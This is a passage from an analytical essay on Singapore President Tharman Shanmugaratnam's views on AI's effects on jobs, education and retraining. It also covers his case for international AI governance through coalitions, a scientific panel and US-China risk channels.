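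The figures and the periods they cover also vary. The World Economic Forum's *The World Bank forecasts a shortfall of 800 million jobs* (2026), which accompanied a Davos session with Tharman and Banga, dates the shortfall to 2035. In April the Atlantic Council's *Ajay Banga on the World Bank Group's jobs agenda and global development* (2026) put the number of new jobs at 420 million, also over a decade. Yet Banga has spread the 1.2 billion over 15 years, first at a technology summit in Singapore (Tabla, 2026, *ATX Summit 2026*) and then in Bangkok. A shortfall of 800 million is 80 million people a year over ten years, but about 53 million a year over 15, a third fewer. In April 2025 Tharman gave different figures, with 600 million young people entering the workforce in five years and 800 million by 2035.

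It is also unclear what he counts as a job. At Davos he said that most of the 800 million would probably end up in informal work or underemployment, or have no work at all. By October 2025 he was saying only that they "will lack jobs". For Africa he specifies formal jobs, saying that 500 million young people will reach working age in a decade and about 165 million will find formal jobs. That is about one formal job for every three people, the same ratio as in his global figures, so the 400 million may be formal jobs too. He also says that as many as 80% of workers in the developing world are already in the informal sector, so the most likely result is hundreds of millions more people in insecure work.

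Training alone cannot close a gap like this. If there are 400 million jobs for 1.2 billion people, better skills mostly change who gets the jobs, unless those skills also attract employers. The organisers of the 2026 Davos session also said that the task would require more than expanded skills training (NL4WorldBank, 2026, *REPLAY*). Tharman agrees, and many of his proposals for Africa have little to do with AI. He wants more electricity and broadband, a working continental free-trade area, and more jobs in processing and selling food. He said in Rome that about 70% of Africa's agricultural jobs are on the farm, compared with 30% to 40% in Europe and the Americas.

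### Small AI and the one-person company

When Tharman's plans for poorer countries involve AI, he mostly means small AI, tools simple enough to run on a phone. Banga said in Bangkok that the term came out of meetings of the Jobs Council that Tharman co-chairs, according to ThaiPublica's *“Small AI” เปิดโอกาสประเทศกำลังพัฒนา* (2026). One example of small AI is a platform for small farmers in India that the World Bank is working on with Google. A farmer who cannot read could point a phone at a diseased plant and order the right insecticide without knowing what the disease is.

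Such tools could clearly raise incomes, but it is less certain that they would create jobs. In Tharman's own example, a country may need fewer farmers if each one can grow more. Banga answers that better incomes keep young people from selling the family plot and joining the urban poor.

Tharman also expects small AI to blur the line between employee and entrepreneur. He told the Bangkok panel about an alliance in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that gives one-person companies shared access to computing power, AI models and professional services. He called these companies a new form of job creation and wants governments to encourage them, since some will later hire other people. But many people in the developing world already work alone, as street vendors, drivers and repairers, without sick pay or a pension. The new companies would be an improvement only if the people running them had the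 protections he has praised elsewhere, such as the injury compensation and social security contributions that Singapore requires for platform workers.

### Training before people lose their jobs

His main remedy for workers in richer countries is early training. At Davos he urged governments to train people while they are still employed and in their prime, rather than wait 15 or 20 years to see what AI does. His model is SkillsFuture, the programme he once led. He believes countries where government, employers and unions work together, as in Singapore, Germany and Scandinavia, will manage best, because individual firms and workers cannot organise enough retraining on their own.

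The record of retraining is mixed. In *What Works?* (2018), David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber pooled more than 200 evaluations of programmes meant to help people into work. On average the effects were close to zero in the first year and became more positive two or three years later, with larger gains from programmes that build skills. This delay supports Tharman's preference for starting to retrain workers before they are laid off, since people who are still earning can wait longer for the benefit. It gives less support to the idea that governments can quickly get large numbers of laid-off workers back into jobs.

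His favourite example of success is Sweden, where, he said in October 2025, over 90% of displaced workers get back into jobs within a year. The figure is impressive but shows little about what the programme adds, because many of those workers would have found jobs anyway. It also doesn't show whether the new jobs pay as much as the old ones. The Swedish system, which employers and unions run together, relies heavily on advice and job-search help, often beginning before the old job ends, so it is better evidence for early help than for retraining.

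Tharman's other examples have a similar limit. Saarland in Germany retrained coal workers for the car industry, and South Korea trained its coal workers to work on power lines. Both had another industry ready to hire them. AI could weaken demand for many kinds of office work at once, which would make it much harder to know what to train people for.

### Applied education and hard thinking

Tharman also wants to change education. He thinks most countries have expanded universities on an academic model once meant for a small minority, and have neglected technical skills. He instead recommends more internships and the dual model, in which students spend substantial time in a firm as part of their course. He argues that people can also gain breadth and soft skills outside a traditional university, since students can learn teamwork and adaptability on the job. He told an audience in Dar es Salaam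 that Africa could skip the academic expansion. Only 9% to 10% of young people in sub-Saharan Africa go on to post-secondary education, so countries there can still build applied colleges and polytechnics first.

But applied skills can go out of date. Programming was once among the safest practical skills a student could choose, yet in 2023 Tharman predicted that AI would take over a large share of it. Georgieva said in Bangkok that what people learn today could soon be obsolete. Tharman seems aware of the problem. He called for "humility in education planning" and told governments not to fixate on one model, because some fields need depth and others breadth.

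In May 2025 Tharman said that the purpose of education is to think well and stay curious, which takes "thinking long and hard", and that much about AI encourages students to avoid this. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, supports his concern. The researchers gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 for maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better while they had it, but after the researchers took it away, they scored 17% worse than classmates who had never used it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. The success of AI tutoring, one of the early wins Tharman hopes for, therefore depends a great deal on how the tutor is designed.

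### Paying firms to hire, and what to do if skills are not enough

Tharman wants governments to pay firms to hire graduates who cannot find a first job. Many governments did this during the financial crisis and the pandemic, and he thinks it may have to become permanent. He said that graduates who wait a year lose skills and "trust in the future", and have to compete with the next cohort. Singapore moved in this direction in 2025, when it introduced traineeships for graduates.

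Hiring subsidies usually waste some money on firms that would have hired anyway. A subsidy also makes juniors cheaper to hire without giving them anything useful to do if AI has taken over the simple tasks people used to learn from. Firms would have to redesign the work too, as Wong asked employers to do on the same day.

All of this assumes that there will be enough work that people, alone or with machines, do better than machines by themselves. At Davos Tharman argued that continual training makes AI more likely to complement workers and less likely to replace them. This is partly right, because a company with capable staff has more reason to build its systems around them. But how much AI can do depends on its developers, and training accountants in Singapore does not change that. If a system can do nearly everything an accountant does at a fraction of the cost, better training will give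 employers little more reason to keep the accountant. Tharman concedes that this could happen, but he has usually said the danger is many years away, and the companies building the technology expect it much sooner.

In that case governments would have to rely mainly on his less prominent remedies. In the Pillay lecture he said that countries may need new wage subsidies, or progressive taxes and transfers, to limit inequality. Wage subsidies help only people with jobs. Transfers also help people without jobs, but governments have to fund them, and a government that relies on taxing wages will collect less as wages shrink. Georgieva told the Bangkok meeting that governments need sources of revenue that take account of fewer people in work and more concentrated capital. Tharman has not said whether he would tax capital more heavily, which is perhaps the hardest question his example raises. He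 does blame much of today's hostility to open markets and international cooperation on the failure to look after workers who lost out to trade and technology.

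## His case for international coordination

That hostility matters to Tharman partly because he thinks no country can protect itself alone from AI's worst harms. In his October 2025 lecture at the IMF, he said governing AI "may be the most complex international challenge we have faced". He still believes rival powers can agree on a few limits. His reasons have hardly changed since 2024, though his proposals have become more specific.

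### Why rivals might agree

Tharman's argument starts with harms that cross borders. A cyberattack or an AI-designed bioweapon can come from anywhere, so a government that regulated its own companies perfectly would still be exposed to risks from companies in other countries.

Tharman adds that governments cannot wait for proof. In 2025 he compared waiting to see how the AI race turns out to waiting to see what happens after the climate passes its tipping points, and leaving someone else to "pick up the pieces".

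Tharman expects self-interest to bring rival powers into international coordination. He argued in 2024 that no major power wants another country's AI systems to go rogue. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he told Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, that there was enough common interest to "rule out the worst while you compete over the best", according to the Istana's transcript.

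The 2024 wording overlooks the difference between wanting other countries to keep their systems under control and being willing to limit your own. The United States and China each want the other to be careful, but would prefer to remain unrestricted themselves. They will reach an agreement only if each fears the other's failures more than it values its own freedom, and if each can check what the other does.

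Nuclear weapons probably meet the first condition. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Attacks by criminals and terrorists may meet it too, because they threaten both the United States and China. Tharman also listed misinformation as a common interest at Davos, but it is much less likely to meet the condition because some governments spread it on purpose.

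### How far the climate comparison goes

Tharman uses the example of climate change to argue for early action. He also uses it to argue that technology leaders should not set the terms of society's future, since nobody lets the big fossil fuel companies dictate climate strategy.

The comparison with climate change works well for timing, because some damage is irreversible in both cases, but it is weaker on evidence. Climate scientists could explain and measure warming long before governments did much about it, whereas Tharman starts from the view that AI scientists do not properly understand what they are building. Ignorance can be a good reason for caution, but negotiators on AI have no equivalent of a temperature target.

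AI should be easier to coordinate on than climate change in one respect, because a handful of companies, most of them in two countries, build the most advanced AI, while greenhouse gases come from countless farms, vehicles and power stations. But the climate record is not very encouraging. Global emissions kept rising for decades after the world set up a scientific panel in 1988 and adopted a UN convention in 1992. Tharman concedes that the 2015 Paris Agreement lacks enforcement, though he thinks it has left the world in a much better place.

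At Davos, Tharman called AI safety a "common interest", a phrase he also applied to a liveable climate and open trade. He does not call it a "global commons" in his main speeches and interviews on the subject. He implies that it is closer to what economists call a public good, which benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. That is why he worries about free riders. Users can deplete a commons, such as a fishery. Public trust might fit that description, but a safe AI system does not become less safe because more people benefit from it.

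### From coalitions to Plan B

Tharman made his first detailed proposal, for "coalitions of the willing", in May 2025. He said that the world should aim for multilateral governance of AI but could not pretend that a whole new architecture would arrive "very soon". In the meantime, he wanted governments, scientists, civil society groups and the companies that build or use AI to agree on norms, sector by sector. The coalitions would create common safety benchmarks and decide how much developers must disclose.

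In the IMF lecture that October, he said the world first needed an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Independent scientists would keep track of AI and advise governments on its opportunities and risks. He noted that the UN was already taking steps to set up such a body. He also said that both the United States and China "must be at the table" because they host the leading developers, a demand he had not made of the coalitions in May.

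Three months later, in *Transcript of President Tharman Shanmugaratnam’s remarks at the World Economic Forum Session*, Tharman (2026) fitted these ideas into a broader plan for world order. He called the existing multilateral system Plan A. Plan B would consist of plurilateral alliances, which are agreements among some countries, each on a shared problem such as AI safety, climate or trade. These countries would go further than the whole world is ready to go, and their agreements would serve as "pathfinders" for Plan A. He urged governments to keep Plan A in the meantime and reform it, including the rule in several organisations that every member must consent to a decision.

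Smaller countries would not have to wait for the major powers. Tharman told Bremmer that the major powers have "got to be at the table". He also said that vulnerable countries are sometimes the first to want guardrails, and that "the major powers eventually come on board". This is realistic about the politics, but it leaves open what the first countries to join could achieve on their own.

His best examples come from trade. The European Union and the South American bloc Mercosur reached a deal after some 30 years, and he credits the shock of the April 2025 American tariffs with speeding it up. He also praised the countries that agreed on common rules for electronic commerce "quite quickly". Those negotiations began in 2019 and did not produce a settled text until 2024, and the United States did not endorse it. Five years, though perhaps quick for a trade agreement, is longer than the time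 between ChatGPT's release and Tharman's speech at Davos.

A partial agreement may also achieve less for AI safety than for trade. Two countries that lower tariffs gain from each other's business even if a third stays out. They would gain much less from carefully testing their own AI models if the most dangerous model came from the third. Tharman told Bremmer that most problems need a "solid core" of countries with enough of the world's trade, emissions or technology. For the most advanced AI, it is hard to see how any group could have enough without at least one of the two superpowers.

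### Trust at home

Tharman also argues that international cooperation depends on trust at home. Citing surveys he did not name, he told the Davos session that people have more faith in international organisations in societies where they trust each other. In his view, leaders who want a stable world order should therefore begin with good jobs and quick help for displaced workers.

If he is right, AI could damage the cooperation that governments need to control it. Synthetic media and lost jobs would reduce trust within countries, and distrustful voters would give their leaders less room to compromise with other countries.

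The link in the surveys may not be causal, though. Well-run countries could have both more trusting citizens and better experiences of international bodies. Tharman also said that most Americans believe in global cooperation, even though he thinks their government has been retreating from it. Public support evidently isn't enough to secure cooperation from the country whose participation matters most.

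### Harder than counting warheads

When Bremmer asked why AI was so difficult to govern, Tharman compared the task with negotiating Cold War arms control pacts and gave three reasons why AI is harder. Private companies develop AI, whereas states controlled nuclear weapons. AI also moves faster than states can comprehend. Inspectors can count warheads, but counting algorithms or tracing their many effects is much more difficult.

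The last of these is only partly true. Developers train the largest models in huge data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. But the count would not show what developers were training, and a finished model is easy to copy. A limit on chips would also restrain developers less each year as programmers find more efficient methods.

Tharman proposes a modest aim for international coordination, which is to guard only against the worst outcomes. That makes an agreement easier to sign, but it doesn't solve the problem of verification. If two governments promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, each still has to trust the other's account of what its software does.

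He also disputes the idea that one country can win. "There is no one AI race," he told Bremmer. He sees separate races in basic research, in putting AI to use in hospitals, factories and robots, and in getting other countries to adopt one's standards and systems. He thinks it very unlikely that either the United States or China will win them all, so they could compete in some and share results in others, such as drug discovery.

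This argument is persuasive for the economy as it is now. In the IMF lecture he said that China was behind in developing models but was moving faster to embed AI across its industries. The heads of the leading AI companies would probably object that the races are connected. If the best models can do much of the research needed to build better ones, and to design drugs and robots too, a lead in the first race could become a lead in the rest. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Anthropic's Amodei, in his September 2026 call for a slowdown, wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world. A lead in applications such as hospital software would not do much to reassure people who believe that.

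### Competition with restraint

Tharman expects the United States and China to "compete furiously" rather than become friends, and he thinks the world will gain from the resulting inventions. He wants restraint where events could get out of control, and he told the Davos session that this was in both countries' interest. In the IMF lecture he compared the two economies to neighbouring ecosystems. He argued that trade and joint research between them can be productive in the same way that life is often richest where a forest meets grassland or a river meets the sea. The danger he sees is complete separation, with each side building its own chips, payment systems and AI.

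Eight months later the two governments took a small step of the kind he had in mind. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed the incident alerts a few days earlier and said he wanted more transparency between the world's top two AI powers.

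Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that such a channel requires only that the two sides recognise their shared vulnerabilities, even if they do not yet trust each other. Tharman's reasoning is very similar. The timing also supports his case, because the agreement came less than three weeks after three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models on a large scale, though Beijing denied this.

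But the two governments have agreed only to talk and have not committed to ruling anything out. Hotlines between them have not always worked. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. As of 17 November, the next round of talks had not taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, pointed out to Lim and Kok that the arrangement did not include the companies, and he expected little change in the competition.

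Status is another obstacle. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argued that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards. Tharman's insistence on including both the United States and China would meet that demand, but Washington would have to accept China as an equal in a field where the US hopes to stay ahead.

### What a small state can do

Tharman's main example of what small countries can contribute is a conference in April 2025, where Singapore brought together AI scientists from around the world, including leading researchers from the United States and China. He told Bremmer that the two countries could no longer easily arrange such a meeting themselves, and that neither government had objected to it. He spoke of "hundreds of scientists", while Cebu Daily News put the number at more than a hundred. Damazo-Santos (2025), in *AI can't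 be left to competitive forces alone, Singapore president says*, reported that the hundred or so people who agreed on the results included industry figures and policymakers.

They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. It covers how to assess a system's risks, how to build a system people can trust, and how to monitor and control it once it is running. Tharman called it "a good example of what it takes" to build a coalition. The agreement was among scientists, about what they need to find out. It did not oblige any company or government to do anything, which may be why neither of the two governments objected.

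A second conference followed in May 2026. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, welcomed offers to fund the research priorities and hoped that the projects would take the work "from dialogue to action". She also announced a scheme to accredit independent AI testers, so that companies buying tests know which testers to trust. The scheme is a modest version of the common benchmarks Tharman had asked for a year earlier, and a small country can set it up on its own.

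Singapore has used its neutrality in other ways. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said in September that countries with different rules could still find common ground on evaluating models, reporting incidents and keeping in contact (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). OpenAI has backed Singapore's call for openness about incidents, and Anthropic has agreed to help the country evaluate models for safety and security.

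Neutrality is harder to maintain when the coalitions take sides. China has invited Singapore to join its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, while the United States leads its own coalition, Pax Silica. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has no common position on either, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Plan B assumes that groups of willing countries will eventually merge into something wider, but they could also become two opposing camps, the outcome Tharman fears most.

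### Singapore's proposal for a UN convention

On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, and leaves the details for later. Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Balakrishnan also said the world might need a body to set common technical standards, and mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. He said it was too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money companies have at stake.

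The proposal is the government's, and Tharman deserves neither credit nor blame for it, because as President he has no part in making policy. It is more ambitious than what he thought achievable in May 2025, when he doubted that new global architecture would come soon. The two positions are still compatible, because Tharman always regarded multilateral governance as the eventual goal, and Balakrishnan offered the convention as an idea to explore, without a draft or a deadline.

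The climate precedent supports Tharman's caution. Negotiators finished the 1992 climate convention in little more than a year, but it contained no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol added them, but it did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

Balakrishnan is more hopeful about the UN. In an October speech, he cited a UN working group on digital security, which Singapore chaired from 2021 to 2025, as proof that countries can still reach consensus in a fractured world (Chee (2026), *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). But the UN's norms for cyberspace are voluntary, and states break them regularly.

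Tharman seems to have said little about international rules for AI since Davos. In May 2026 he was guest of honour at the Asia Tech x Singapore gala, where he had given his two main AI speeches. PR Newswire's *ATxSummit 2026 Opens with Shared Regional Ambition* (2026), the organiser's release, mentions no speech by him this time. In Bangkok in October he spoke about jobs, as Tham reported, so it is unclear whether the events of the autumn have made him more hopeful about new institutions.

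### Free riders, slow science and absent powers

Tharman rejects a slowdown because some would free-ride on the restraint of others, but they could free-ride on a coalition too. A company that skips expensive safety tests can release its model sooner than a rival that does them, and a country that ignores the coalition's rules can invite that company to move there. He said in 2025 that governments must take part so that "we don't get free riders", but a government can only bind companies in its jurisdiction.

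The best defence of his position is that coalitions require less of companies than a slowdown would. A company that stopped work for a year could lose its lead, whereas reporting an incident or publishing a test result does it little harm, so it has less reason to cheat. This also limits what coalitions can do. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, someone has to hold the model back, and the company then faces the same temptation to cheat as in a slowdown. Tharman can treat free-riding as fatal to a slowdown but manageable for coalitions only if his coalitions avoid the decisions that require companies to give up the most.

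A climate-style panel has a different weakness, which is its slow pace. The IPCC published its last full assessment in 2023, more than eight years after the one before, and governments approve its summaries line by line. At that pace, a report on AI would describe obsolete models. To avoid this, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and asked it for a report every year. Another group of experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published an *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and began issuing shorter updates between editions that October.

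The panel Tharman wanted now exists, but it may have bigger problems than speed. Its mandate excludes military uses, where he thinks rivals have the clearest reason to cooperate. The United States opposed the appointment of its members in February 2026. The scientists can still give good advice, but a government that objected to the panel can easily ignore their advice.

The UN also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Governments designed it as a place to exchange views, not to negotiate a treaty, and Singapore used it that way. Teo (2026), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue*, described what her country had learnt about infrastructure, data and public trust, and compared governing AI to tending a garden. Such meetings give smaller countries a voice, as Tharman wants, but they do not put pressure on a developer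 that is about to release a dangerous model.

Tharman told Bremmer that Europe has leverage because it is a major market for AI. That leverage could put pressure on developers even if their own governments stay out of a coalition. The European Union's AI Act already applies to companies that sell general-purpose models there, wherever they have their headquarters. A larger group of countries could make common safety tests a condition of sale, so companies that refused the tests would lose customers. This would work best for finished products and do much less about unreleased models, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in.
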